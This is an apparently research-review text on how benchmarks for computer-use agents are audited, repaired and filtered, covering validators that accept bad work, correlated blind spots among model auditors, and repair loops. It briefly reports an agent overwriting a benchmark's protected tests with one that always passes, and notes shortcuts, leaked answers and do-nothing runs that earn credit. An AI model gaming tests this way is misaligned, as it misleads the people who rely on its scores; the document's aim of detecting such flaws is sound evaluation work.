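When a language model triages failures in apps with a visual interface, its evidence should include screenshots. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet review 150 failed attempts from five hand-built benchmarks. With screenshots, GPT-5.5 identified 14 attempts as correct work that the validator had rejected, and Claude Sonnet identified 10. Without screenshots, they identified 8 and 6.

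### Checking a task before explaining a failure

*ProbeAgent* generates new tasks from ones an agent has failed and explains why the agent fails the new tasks, so it provides some direct evidence about generated environments. Before explaining a failure, it runs the reference solution and a do-nothing control on the new task and has a separate agent review the task.

Most drafts were rejected. In 1,451 rounds of building, the two runs ruled out 349 drafts, and the reviewing agent rejected another 638 that had passed them. The problem it reported most often, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that would let an agent pass without doing the intended work. In 255 rounds, it found that the validator enforced a requirement missing from the instruction.

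If an agent then fails an approved task, a model reads the trajectory and proposes a cause. ProbeAgent tests this explanation by building related tasks that change the data or setting but keep the suspected trigger. For example, if the suspected cause is that the agent stopped before saving a report, the new tasks also require a saved file. ProbeAgent attributes the error to the agent's general behaviour if there are at least three such tasks and the error recurs in at least two-thirds of them. Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, 20 met that standard. For 48, the error never recurred. For the other 51, it recurred in too few tasks or there were too few tasks to tell.

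Two annotators checked 30 of the resulting descriptions against the trajectories. One accepted 28 and the other 26, an average of 90%. Each also correctly rejected 25 of 30 descriptions taken from similar failures. This is good evidence that the descriptions fit what happened, but the annotators weren't asked whether the tasks were fair. "The agent saved the file in the wrong format" can accurately describe a failure on a task that never specified the format.

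A manual audit of 20 approved environments suggests that this is a real concern. Although all 20 had passed every automatic check, one had a wrong expected answer, and five more were ambiguous about the output format but had validators that required details such as exact spacing. Those six make up 30% of the sample, though the sample is small. The tests on related tasks may not catch unstated format rules, because a model that writes the same rule into each new task will make the agent's apparent error recur.

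### Shared blind spots

In ProbeAgent, the same model, GPT-5.6-sol, builds the tasks, reviews them, explains the failures and judges whether explanations match. The reviewer works in a separate session and can't edit anything, so it can't cover up a fault, but it has the same knowledge and tendencies as the model that built the task. Suppose a model writes a task about "the 2010 season" in football and bases the validator on 2010/2011. A reviewer that interprets the phrase the same way won't notice the ambiguity, and a validation agent with the same interpretation will pass.

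*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this effect in ordinary question answering. Models that graded other models' answers tended to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, and often graded models from the same provider especially leniently.

How much a second auditor helps depends on how far its misses overlap with those of the first. If two auditors miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the defects, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

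$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study pairs of models that judge whether statements are true. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each auditor misses 30% of defects, both would miss 9% if their errors were independent, 17% with a correlation of 0.36, and 14% with a correlation of 0.26. Switching to another family therefore helps a little, but making either auditor more accurate may help more. In the study, both models accepted a false statement 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method of reading the models, the rate was slightly higher for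 different families.

BenchGuard's results fit this pattern. Given how many of the 24 BIXBench problems each of the five models missed, together they would have missed about one if their errors were independent, but they missed four. Using all five still helped, since the best single model missed 11.

Adding models is less useful when they vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth about as much as

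$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. These were language questions, not software audits, so the exact numbers won't carry over. But they do suggest that builders should treat a flag from any one model as a reason to look, and be cautious about taking several "no defect" verdicts as proof that a task is sound.

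In Dong and colleagues' audit, two models from different companies judged 150 actual failed attempts and gave the same verdict on 139. Two groups of people reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all 11 on which the models disagreed. On those 104, the models agreed with each other 89% of the time and the human groups agreed with each other 86% of the time, but the models agreed with the human groups only 76–82% of the time. Models that make the same errors would produce this result, although the people may also have been wrong in some cases.

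### What people still have to decide

A model can't tell from the files or the trajectory whether installing packages is part of a task, or whether an agent should have to find the calendar in a mail app. The builders have to decide such questions based on what they want to measure. If they write down their decisions, a model can apply them, which would probably remove many of the false alarms in Mohl and colleagues' test. A person should also approve each repair, as Tu and colleagues recommend, because changing an instruction or a validator can change what the task measures.

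People also need to check some tasks that no model flagged, since that is the only way to learn what the models miss. In the Terminal-Bench audit, eight of the 54 unflagged tasks were defective. Checking 10 of the 54 at random would have had an 83% chance of finding at least one. It helps if the reviewer tries the task before reading the model's diagnosis, because a fluent but wrong diagnosis can lead the reviewer to make the same mistake.

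In ScaleWoB, experts review every failure by the validation agent. A model could sort that queue with the most suspicious failures first, and its mistakes would only slow the review. If it removed failures from the queue instead, a later check would have to catch each defect it missed. With recall like that of the Terminal-Bench workflow, more than a quarter of the defects in the queue would never reach the experts.

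## Repairing an environment and testing it again

After reviewers confirm a defect, the fix can fail or break something else. In ScaleWoB, defective apps go back to the coding agents for repair and then through the same tests again. Papers on other systems describe this loop in more detail.

### One defect, from report to re-test

In the generated shop, for example, nobody can buy a wireless mouse, partly because "Add to cart" changes the screen but not the stored cart. A useful defect report includes the button's location, the stored cart before and after the click, and the tasks the defect blocks. The coding agent would have to guess what to fix if the report were only "The agent couldn't buy the mouse."

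Next, someone has to choose which component to change. For this defect, it is clearly the button's code. The choice is less obvious for another defect in the same shop, where no button can set the order status that the validator requires. Either adding a working order button or loosening the validator to accept a mouse in the cart would let the task pass. But the instruction is to place the order, so adding the button is the right repair.

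Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report that their system repaired this shop by adding the missing cart page, connecting "Add to cart" to the stored cart, and adding an order step that sets the status. It also changed the mouse's price to $24.99 on every page, because that was the price in the database. The task needs a mouse under $30. If the database had held the other price, $34.99, copying it to every page would have made the pages agree but could have left the task impossible.

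The builders have to reset the app to its starting state before testing it again. Otherwise, a computer mouse left in the shopping cart by an earlier attempt could make a button that still doesn't work look repaired. They then rerun the blocked task, followed by the app's other tasks. If all the tasks work, they accept the repair. If not, they try another repair, and they usually discard the task if the problem remains after a set number of rounds.

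### Choosing which defect to repair first

Raw generated sites have about 12 defects each, and some repairs only make sense after others. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' system looks for defects with fixed rules, such as a test for dead links, and with four language-model checkers, one each for structural, semantic, consistency and feasibility defects. Every report includes a type, a location, the affected object, a severity from 0 to 1, evidence and the checker's confidence. The system then works through these steps:

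1. It merges reports that have the same type, location and object into one defect $d$, and calculates a combined confidence.
2. It asks related checkers to look again. After a structural defect, for example, the feasibility checker re-examines the affected tasks.
3. It accepts the defect for repair if either the confidence or the severity is above a threshold.
4. It gives each accepted defect a priority score.
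5. It repairs the highest-scoring defect that isn't waiting for another repair, and edits only what the defect report refers to.
6. It re-checks pages within one link of the repair, along with the affected tasks and controls.
7. It repeats the process until no accepted critical defect remains and a search program can find a route through every task.

The combined confidence in the first step is a weighted average:

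$$\text{conf}(d) = \frac{\sum_j \omega_j\, c_j(d)}{\sum_j \omega_j}$$

Here $c_j(d)$ is the confidence of checker $j$, $\omega_j$ is a weight for that checker's reliability, and both sums cover only the checkers that reported the defect. A checker that didn't report the defect therefore doesn't lower the result, but a second report with lower confidence does. If two equally reliable checkers report a defect with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, while the first checker alone would have given 0.9. The second step partly corrects this, because a checker that confirms an uncertain report raises the report's confidence, and one that rejects the report removes it.

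If severity alone is enough to accept a defect, a single checker's report can lead to the repair of a severe defect, such as a missing checkout button, even when the checker isn't very confident. But some false reports of severe defects also lead to edits.

The priority score is

$$\text{score}(d) = \lambda_1\,\text{sev}(d) + \lambda_2 \log(1 + \text{dep}(d)) + \lambda_3\,\text{scope}(d) - \lambda_4\,\text{cost}(d)$$

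where $\text{sev}$ is severity, $\text{dep}$ is the number of other defects that depend on this one, $\text{scope}$ is the number of pages and tasks affected, $\text{cost}$ is the estimated difficulty of the repair, and the $\lambda$ values are fixed weights. The logarithm keeps long chains of dependent defects from dominating. Ten dependent defects raise that term only about 3.5 times as much as one does.

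The system repairs what a problem depends on before the problem itself, even if the problem has a higher score. For example, if a control fails to update the data that a task needs, the system repairs the control before the task's remaining problems.

Not every site can have met the stopping rule, because about 5% of tasks still had no route at the end. Progress also levelled off after three or four rounds. A repair loop therefore needs a limit on rounds as well as a definition of success.

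### Results of the repair algorithm

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues applied several methods of checking to the same 500 raw sites:

| Method of checking | Tasks with a route | Human success | Minutes per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 36.9% | – |
| Fixed rules | 53.2% | 27.2% | 0.5 |
| One language-model checker | 70.4% | 54.3% | 12 |
| Majority vote over five checks | 79.6% | 69.1% | 35 |
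| AutoGen, a general multi-agent system | 88.7% | 89.2% | 28 |
| The full algorithm | 94.8% | 91.4% | 18 |

The full algorithm cut the average number of defects per site from 12.4 to 3.3, and the number that blocked tasks from 4.9 to 0.7. With fixed rules alone, more tasks had a route but people completed fewer of them, possibly because the repairs reconnected pages that led people the wrong way.

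The search program that measured the share of tasks with a route also guided the repairs, so the 94.8% could be too high. A separately written search program found routes for 92.9% of tasks in a sample of 720, and the researchers could complete 91.7% of the 240 tasks they replayed themselves. The improvement is therefore real, but the average site has about 14 tasks, and roughly one of them is still impossible.

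Finding the blocked tasks contributed more than repairing defects in the right order. The share of tasks with a route fell to 75.6% without the feasibility checker, but only to 90.2% without the priority score, though removing the score increased the time per site from 18 minutes to 25. Using more tokens doesn't explain the whole gain, because a version that used about as many tokens as the single checker reached 87.4%.

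Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also tested the checkers and repairs on the 80 raw sites whose defects they had labelled by hand. The checkers found 87.2% of the defects, and 91.5% of their reports were correct. For feasibility defects, they found a larger share (91.6%), but a smaller share of their reports was correct (87.8%). This is a good trade-off because a missed feasibility defect leaves a task impossible. Of the repairs, 90.8% removed the defect without creating another critical one, and 2.7% were edits made in response to a false alarm.

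Together, these rates imply that a single pass would fix about 79% of the defects:

$$0.872 \times 0.908 \approx 0.79$$

The checkers found about 14 defects per site, so if 9% of repairs go wrong, the average site has at least one bad repair after the first pass. Even a fairly accurate repair system therefore has to test its repairs.

### What a repair may change

*FACET*, the generator of command-line tasks, limits each repair to one component. A router reads the record of the failed run and picks the part to fix: the environment for a build failure, the reference solution if it crashes, or the validator if its tests are faulty. When the instruction doesn't match the environment, the router chooses which of the two to fix. After every repair, the system tests the whole task again in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software. It never accepts a task based on the container used for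 debugging, where leftover files could make a broken task pass.

A task gets up to five rounds of repair. Of the 7,446 tasks that reached this stage, 2,856 passed without repair, 3,222 passed after repair, and the system discarded the other 1,368. Discarding tasks at the first failure would have lost the 3,222 repaired tasks, which make up more than half of the final 6,078.

The router can still pick the wrong component. Suppose a reference solution doesn't create a required file, and the validator correctly rejects the result. If the router attributes the failure to the validator, the repair may remove the check for that file, and the validator will then accept the incorrect solution. Five rounds give the system five chances to make the solution and validator consistent, but they can be consistent and still be wrong.

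FACET creates a similar risk by running the reference solution first and then writing a validator with the result in view. On a shared set of inputs, 46.5% of tasks made this way were valid before repair, compared with 24.2% when the validator was written before the solution. Seeing the real files and formats surely helps, but a validator written this way may also repeat the solution's mistakes. The repaired tasks are worth auditing separately to see whether they contain more of these mistakes than tasks that passed without repair.

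When a build fails, FACET also shows the repair agent the original specification, so that the agent doesn't drop a requirement just to get the software running. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) goes further and forbids repairs from making any change to the specification.

One system rebuilds mobile apps from recordings of people using the real ones. Before writing any code, it combines the recordings into a model of the app's pages, its data, and what each action does under which conditions. If two recordings conflict and nothing on screen explains the difference, the system leaves that behaviour out. It then freezes the model, so repairs can change only the code. If the code still can't reproduce a recorded workflow after three waves of repair, the system drops that workflow.

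A separate checker replays each workflow in the rebuilt app and compares the replay with the original recording. It reports the step where the two differ, with the expected and observed states, but can't edit anything. It also has no access to the app model, the generated validator or the repair log, so it is less likely to repeat the builder's mistakes.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured what this independence adds on 200 workflows from ten apps. They counted a workflow as faithful only if it passed six checks, including whether each action had the right effect and whether the data were correct:

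| | Independent replay | The system validates its own work |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow reaches its endpoint | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Actions have the right effects | 93.8% | 85.0% |
| All six checks pass | 91.1% | 79.1% |

Self-validation would have scored slightly higher than independent checking on a test of the endpoint alone. But agents trained in the independently checked apps kept 94.0% of their simulated improvement when tested on real phones, compared with only 54.7% for those trained in the self-validated apps. A language model graded the workflows, and people who relabelled 1,200 of its assessments agreed with it 90.2% of the time.

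Freezing a specification helps only if the specification is right, and an invented app has no recordings to derive one from. Its builders can still freeze the instruction and the outcome the user wants. In the mouse shop, this would allow the new order button but rule out the looser validator.

### Rounds of human review

*WebHarbor*, a collection of 153 imitation websites with 3,518 tasks, uses human reviewers. They compare each site with the original and carry out every task from start to finish. For each defect, they give a coding agent a specific repair request. After the agent makes the repair, they check the affected tasks again, and they repeat this process until they approve the site.

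The average site goes through two to three rounds of one to two hours each. For the whole collection, that comes to

$$153 \times 2 \times 1 = 306 \quad\text{to}\quad 153 \times 3 \times 2 = 918$$

hours, or about 11 to 32 hours for each of the 29 reviewers. It doesn't include the time that other contributors spent directing the coding agents.

This is little time for what a round covers, perhaps too little. The average site has 23 tasks, so a round that covers all of them leaves about three to five minutes per task, including the comparison with the real site. One task in the imitation of Thumbtack, a marketplace for local services, involves reading a cost guide, requesting quotes from several exterminators, hiring one, marking the job complete, leaving a review and checking that it appears. A reviewer could do that in five minutes but would have little time left to try other routes.

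*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes six imitation apps, including an email service and a calendar, that needed slightly more rounds of repair. A coding agent built them from recordings of people using the real services. The first versions typically had dead buttons, missing edge cases and actions that changed the data inconsistently. After three to five rounds of human feedback, the apps' visible behaviour matched the recordings. This is a clear stopping point, but it doesn't test behaviour that isn't visible or actions that nobody took in the recordings.

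### Repairs that only seem to work

A repair can remove a symptom without fixing its cause. In the real app for Meituan, a Chinese platform for food delivery and other services, tapping "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation and leaves the setting unchanged. One rebuilt version that Wang, Zhou and colleagues used for comparison turned the setting off at the first tap. It passed a check of the setting's final value, even though it let agents skip the confirmation. A coding agent given the complaint "the setting doesn't turn off" could easily make the same change.

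Repairs can also fit an app to the route that one validation agent took. In ScaleWoB's "Client Sync" task, the agent searched the mail for an event that was in the calendar. If a coding agent received that trajectory and added a large calendar button next to the search box, the validation agent would probably pass, and so would many others. But the app would be less like Gmail, and the task would no longer test whether an agent can find a calendar behind a side menu. Testing the repaired app with an agent that played no part in the loop would show whether other routes work, but not that the task had become easier. A person has to check that by comparing the new version with the original intention.

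WebHarbor's instructions for coding agents include a separate stage to stop tasks from becoming too easy. Each search should return at least six plausible items. At least five should miss exactly one of the task's requirements, such as the price or colour, and only one to three should meet them all. The coding agents must also remove answers from search results if the task is supposed to require opening a product page. These rules are useful after repairs too, because a coding agent that adds missing data for a task may add only the item the task asks for.

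Sometimes a useless repair passes by luck. Suppose the validation agent completes a certain task 40% of the time, fails once, and a reviewer wrongly blames the app. If the coding agent then makes a pointless edit, the task still has a 40% chance of passing the re-test. With up to five rounds of edits, the chance that at least one re-test passes is

$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$$

The task was already sound, but the app now contains unnecessary edits, each of which could have broken something. Running the old version alongside the repaired one guards against this, like the placebo runs in Canale and Soulis's experiment. FACET mostly avoids the problem because it tests repairs with a fixed reference solution instead of an agent whose choices vary.

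### Why every task needs another test

Tasks in the same app share code and data, so a repair for one can break another. Suppose a second task in the mouse shop asks for the cheapest mouse, and the validator's stored answer is a different model at $29.99. If a repair lowers the first mouse's price in the database from $34.99 to $24.99, that answer becomes wrong. The second task passed before the repair, and nothing on the page looks broken.

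Tools that pass their own tests can still fail when they are used together. *AgentOmnia* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that repairs generated environments at three levels. It first makes sure that an environment starts, then that each tool works, and finally that the tools leave the shared data in a valid state when they are used together. These environments have about 51 tools each, which makes about 1,275 pairs, so nobody can test every combination after every repair. Running all the existing tasks at least covers the combinations that affect scores.

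Even a small risk per task adds up. If a repair breaks each other task with probability $q$, and the app has $n$ tasks, the chance that it breaks at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^{n-1}$$

With 14 tasks and a 1% risk for each, this is about 12% per repair, and a raw site needs around a dozen repairs. (The formula assumes that tasks break independently. In practice, a fault in shared code tends to break several at once, which makes such faults less frequent but more damaging.)

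The systems differ in how much they retest after a repair. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' system re-checks only the area around the repair, which saves time but depends on a complete list of affected tasks. If that list omits the "cheapest mouse" task, nobody will notice the wrong answer. Under WebHarbor's instructions, coding agents must rerun all the tasks in a browser after changing a site, check that unrelated account data haven't changed, and confirm that a reset restores the database exactly. A builder could run the local check after each edit and the full set of checks at the end of a round.

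A full run with a validation agent produces false alarms. If the agent passes each sound task 80% of the time, it will fail an average of 2.6 of 13 sound tasks even if the repair broke nothing. Replaying the recorded actions from earlier successful attempts takes less compute and can be done first. If the replay passes, the known route still works. A failed replay may mean that the repair broke the task or just moved a button, so an agent or a person needs to try the task afresh. If the repair changes data that the expected answers depend on, those answers need checking too.

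### How discarding tasks changes a benchmark

Some tasks still fail when the builders stop making repairs. Discarding them removes many impossible tasks, but it also biases the benchmark towards tasks the validation agent can solve, and this bias may be large.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 search tasks and 50 tasks that involve dragging sliders, and all of them are sound. Agent A passes 90% of the search tasks and 20% of the slider tasks, and agent B does the opposite. The builders use agent A for validation, run it once on each task, and discard every task it fails. They would keep about 45 search tasks and 10 slider tasks:

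| | All 100 tasks | The 55 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are search tasks | 50% | 82% |
| Agent A's expected score | 55% | 77% |
| Agent B's expected score | 55% | 33% |

The two agents are equally good on the full set, but the filtered set makes A look more than twice as good. In general, if tasks of type $i$ make up a share $w_i$ of the benchmark, and the validation agent passes each with probability $p_i$, their share after $k$ attempts becomes

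$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,[1-(1-p_i)^k]}{\sum_j w_j\,[1-(1-p_j)^k]}$$

when the builders keep every task that passes at least once. More attempts help a lot with moderately hard tasks. After 16 attempts, 97% of the slider tasks would survive. But a task that the agent completes only 1% of the time would have just a 15% chance of surviving, and such tasks are often the ones that distinguish the strongest agents.

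Keeping only tasks that a model has already solved can leave a collection with easier tasks, and FACET's comparison of task collections fits this pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made three attempts at each of 100 tasks from several collections. It passed 83% of attempts on Endless Terminals, whose builders kept only tasks that o3 had solved, and 27% on FACET's tasks. FACET requires a working reference solution for each task but doesn't require an agent to have solved it. The filter probably explains only part of the difference, because FACET's tasks also have about four times as many tests each.

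A pipeline that repairs badly may also end up with mostly easy tasks, because simple tasks have fewer parts that can be inconsistent with each other. FACET and a simpler version of its pipeline started from the same 500 inputs. The simpler version produced 78 valid tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 81% of attempts on them. FACET produced 350, nearly half of them through repair, and the model passed 25% of attempts. But the two pipelines also design tasks differently, which could explain some of the gap, and a low pass rate doesn't always mean that the tasks are good and hard. In 54% of failed attempts on FACET's tasks, the agent missed only one or two checks. This could happen because the agent was careless or because the validator checked a requirement that the instruction doesn't mention.

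Using known solutions instead of agents doesn't completely remove the bias. WebForge's replay rejected shopping and booking tasks about three times as often as information tasks, so discarding every rejected task would have left the benchmark with a smaller share of shopping and booking tasks.

WebHarbor filters its test set differently. Five models attempted the candidate tasks, and the builders kept only those where a scripted validator and an AI judge agreed on most attempts. A task that no model can do can pass this filter, because both graders will mark the attempts as failed. This applies to impossible tasks as well as sound ones, so the filter is safe only because people had already carried out every task.

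Discarding unsolved tasks makes more sense in training than in a benchmark, because an agent learns little from tasks it never completes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues remove training tasks that a separate model can't solve. For a benchmark, it is better to set unsolved tasks aside until a person or a stronger agent has tried them. If the builders also publish how many tasks of each type they discarded, readers can at least see which abilities the benchmark no longer tests.

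## Tasks that pass although something is wrong

ScaleWoB's experts read only failed attempts, so a false pass can go unnoticed. A false pass can occur when the validator accepts bad work, the app has a shortcut, or the agent can read the answer somewhere.

Reading more failures wouldn't help much, because if a validator's only fault is being too lenient, every failure on its task is a real agent error. An expert who triages that failure will correctly blame the agent and have no reason to open the validator's code. Repairs add to the problem, because builders loosen validators that cause failures by rejecting good work but don't hear about those that accept bad work.

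A stronger validation agent also leaves more attempts unreviewed, because no expert sees passing attempts at this stage. On the 120 released tasks, the best agent in the ScaleWoB paper would leave 51 attempts unreviewed, and an agent with an 80% success rate would leave 96. The final manual check may miss false passes too, because a reviewer who does a task correctly and sees it pass learns only that the validator accepts correct work.

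Published audits also often leave out passed attempts. Dong and colleagues reviewed only failed attempts, so their results can't show how often the benchmarks they audited pass bad work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) covers both passes and failures, and a good part of its most serious findings concern tasks that agents had passed.

### A wrong purchase that passes

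The artbook task requires a new shipping address with the recipient name "TestUser". The validator published by Liu, Ye and colleagues finds the first order whose title contains the book's name and gives a score of 100 if that order's address contains "TestUser".

Suppose an agent reaches the checkout and opens the saved address of a Li Wei instead of creating a new one. It taps the name field and types without clearing it first, an easy mistake because clearing text is a separate command in ScaleWoB. The recipient is now "Li WeiTestUser". The agent saves the change, orders three copies and pays. It has created no address, spoiled an existing one, got the name wrong and bought two books too many. The validator finds the title and the text "TestUser", so the attempt scores 100. (This assumes that the app lets users edit saved addresses and change the quantity.)

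The validator's verdict can also be arbitrary. If an agent orders the book to the wrong address, notices, and orders it again correctly, the list contains two matching orders, and the validator checks only the first. Whether two orders should count as success is debatable, but the verdict shouldn't depend on how the app sorts them.

Liu, Ye and colleagues argue that their validators can check success with perfect precision because the builders control the app's state. That access helps in another task in the same app, which passes only if the stored theme colour and video quality exactly equal the requested values. The artbook validator has the same access but doesn't check that the address is new, which would mean comparing the final state with the starting one. A stricter version would require exactly one more order and one more address than before, with a single artbook in the order and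 exactly "TestUser" as the new recipient. Zhu and colleagues recommend also checking data that the task shouldn't affect, which would catch the spoiled address.

Two more of the published tasks may pass without any action by the agent, depending on the app's sample data. One asks the agent to add *The Knockout* to the user's collections, and the validator checks only that it is there at the end. While building the app, the coding agent added some sample collections to improve the first impression. If *The Knockout* was among them, the task was complete before the agent being tested did anything. The other task asks the agent to redeem a one-day VIP pass with points, and any past transaction with that title would satisfy the validator. Running both validators immediately after a reset would show whether either task already passes.

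### Answers in the return format

Each ScaleWoB task comes with a description of the values it involves. For tasks that need an answer, the description tells the agent what format to use. The model that writes these descriptions tends to fill in the actual values. In the published list, for example, the recipient's name is fixed as "TestUser" and the pink theme as "#FF3366". The builders automatically remove such fields before the agent sees the format, which they say is to avoid confusing it. The artbook task needs no answer, so an agent given a form with one permitted value might not know what to do with it.

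Removing the values also keeps the format from revealing the answer. In another kind of task, the agent must find how much the user spent in a certain year, and the answer is a number such as 130.2. If the format fixed the price at 130.2, an agent could return it without opening any pages, and the attempt would look as successful as one in which the agent had added up the orders. But the filter covers only fields marked as constant, so the answer could remain in a description or an example, as in the Gym-Anything task whose sample answer was the correct count.

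The test program still needs the removed values, because the artbook validator searches for whatever name the program passes to it and doesn't contain the name "TestUser" itself. If the program passed on a value from the agent, the agent could return an empty name, and any address would match, since every string contains the empty string.

ScaleWoB's agents act only through the screen, so they can't normally reach the validator or the stored data. Agents with more access need stronger barriers. SWE-Lancer, a hand-built software benchmark, stored its tests in a password-protected archive that agents could overwrite without the password. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without solving any tasks.

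### An agent that does nothing

The easiest test for false passes is to run the validator on an untouched environment. In the best-known example of a failure, a do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. Where the agent should refuse a request, the validator accepts any unchanged database. An agent that prints the whole database would pass another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, because their validators only search the reply for a piece of text.

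Refusal is the right outcome in such tasks, so requiring an unchanged database is reasonable, but it isn't enough. The validator could also require the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer that the change isn't allowed. The newer τ²-bench has the same weakness. *Veritas* covers 146 of its airline and banking tasks and identifies 24 in which the correct solution leaves the database unchanged. On 23 of these, an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

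Testing whether a validator rejects unfinished work requires the task's real starting state, which isn't always empty. In one scientific task, an agent writes a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment comes with a placeholder program that always returns the centre of the plate. The official tests reject it, but a new validator written by an ordinary coding agent accepted the placeholder because it checked only that the answer was a point on the plate. Validators from two other coding agents had the same flaw. The system in *Veritas* wrote a validator that simulated damage at three known points and required the program to find them, which the placeholder couldn't do.

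### Near misses

A validator can reject an untouched environment and still accept sloppy work. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, therefore test each validator on several prepared states before they use a task to train agents. Let $e(s)$ be the score, from 0 to 1, that the validator gives to state $s$. With a starting state $s_0$, a solved state $s^+$ and near misses $s_1^-, \dots, s_K^-$, the conditions are

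$$e(s_0) = 0, \qquad e(s^+) = 1, \qquad e(s_k^-) < 1 \text{ for every } k$$

Four different language models write the task, the starting state, the validator, and the solved and near-miss states. The near misses imitate realistic errors by changing a detail of one operation, leaving an operation out, or completing it only partly. An ordinary program then runs the validator on every state. If any condition fails, the system rewrites the validator, generates new test states and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

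Applied to the artbook task, the test would look like this (assuming that the sample data contain no artbook order):

| Final state | Correct verdict | Published validator |
|---|---|---|
| No order | Fail | Fail |
| One artbook, sent to a new address for "TestUser" | Pass | Pass |
| One artbook, sent to the old address | Fail | Fail |
| One artbook, sent to the old address with the recipient renamed "TestUser" | Fail | Pass |
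| One artbook, sent to a new address for "TestUser2" | Fail | Pass |
| The correct order plus an unrelated purchase | Fail | Pass |

Three of the four near misses pass, so the test would reject this validator. But if the model had generated only the first near miss, the validator would have met every condition. People who write such tests should therefore publish the states they tried. *EnvOS* (2026) similarly describes an evaluator as "tested within stated bounds, not certified correct in general".

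The conditions have other gaps. They allow a near miss to score 0.95, which is harmless if only a full score counts as a pass but not if the benchmark gives partial credit. They require only one solved state to pass, so a validator could meet them and still reject every other good solution. And because the system always rewrites the validator, a wrong test state can make a good validator worse. For example, if the model mislabels an acceptable result as a near miss, the rewritten validator may reject that result.

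*Veritas* closes some of these gaps with additional tests, including equivalents, which differ harmlessly from the reference solution and must pass. It also tests whether the test states cover every check in the validator. Deleting any one check should cause at least one state to get the wrong verdict. A person reviews every mismatch between expected and actual verdicts, because the state itself may be at fault. *Veritas* applies the full set of tests to only some of its benchmarks.

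### How often official validators accept bad work

*Veritas* (November 2026) also reports what such tests find in the official validators of hand-built benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the researchers ran | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Right and wrong solutions aimed at suspected faults | 27 of 82 validators defective |
| DeepSWE | Reference solution with one block of changes removed | 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks |
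| τ²-bench | Reference solution with one step missing or one value changed | 33 of 146 tasks accepted at least one |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Shortened or corrupted solutions | 6 of 33 tasks accepted a defective one |

In Agents' Last Exam, one validator checks a program that assigns transactions to customers. It compares five totals but doesn't check which customer got which transaction, so it gives full marks when every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer". Another validator searches the code of a survival analysis for five patterns without running it, and passes a version that replaces the survival times with random numbers. The 27 defects also include validators that are too strict, such as one that gives a score of zero to standard commands for a computing cluster. Of the 158 suspected faults that a second model tried and failed to refute, 91 made a validator too lenient and 29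 made it too strict. The rest were crashes, inconsistencies and missing checks.

The figure of 27 is probably too low. The researchers ran examples for only 70 of the 158 suspected faults. They confirmed 36 and refuted two, while one example didn't run and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in their setup. If unconfirmed faults also count, 62 of the 82 validators have at least one. Many of the unconfirmed faults are likely to be real, since 36 of the 38 conclusive tests confirmed the fault.

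The DeepSWE figure could also be too high, because *Veritas* treats any solution with a missing block as incomplete, and some blocks may not matter. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions, and a manual review found that 34 of those 44 still met every requirement. Without a similar review, it is hard to say how many of DeepSWE's 36 tasks reward incomplete work.

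*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of the hand-built desktop benchmark. People read every attempt that the benchmark's scripts had passed and found no false passes. All the scripts' errors were false failures, often because a script expected one particular solution. These results are compatible with *Veritas*, which shows what validators would accept rather than what agents did. A lenient validator distorts a score only when an agent makes the mistake it overlooks, and a new agent may make different mistakes.

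Generated validators may start out too strict rather than too lenient. On Terminal-Bench, those written by *Veritas*'s system rejected the do-nothing agent on 97% of tasks but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. ScaleWoB's loop is well suited to finding overly strict validators, because experts read the failures that result when good work is rejected. But as experts fix those validators, overly lenient ones will make up a growing share of the faulty validators that remain. The Terminal-Bench results don't transfer exactly to ScaleWoB, because its coding agents can see and edit the app's code when they write a validator.

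### Reading the passes

Another way to find false passes is to read successful attempts. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks, checks for both kinds of scoring error before release. People designed most of its tasks, partly because tasks proposed by language models tended to overlook alternative solutions and invite exploits. Each task goes through three stages:

1. A coding agent writes tests for the scoring code, covering the expected routes to a solution.
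2. Two people independently complete the task and check whether the instruction is solvable and the scoring matches its purpose.
3. Several strong agents attempt the task, and their trajectories reveal gaps in the scoring and solutions that the task's author hadn't considered.

To find false passes, reviewers and coding agents look for ways to earn credit without doing what the user wanted, such as editing files or browser storage directly. In one example, the user asks for the shortest walking route, but the validator checks only the points along the way, so a driving route would pass. To find false failures, the reviewers look for good solutions that lose points over harmless differences in format. They then loosen the check, make the instruction more precise, or drop the task. Doing both audits together matters because fixing one error can cause the other. A validator that accepts only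 one exact walking route would reject the driving route, but it might also reject an equally short walk.

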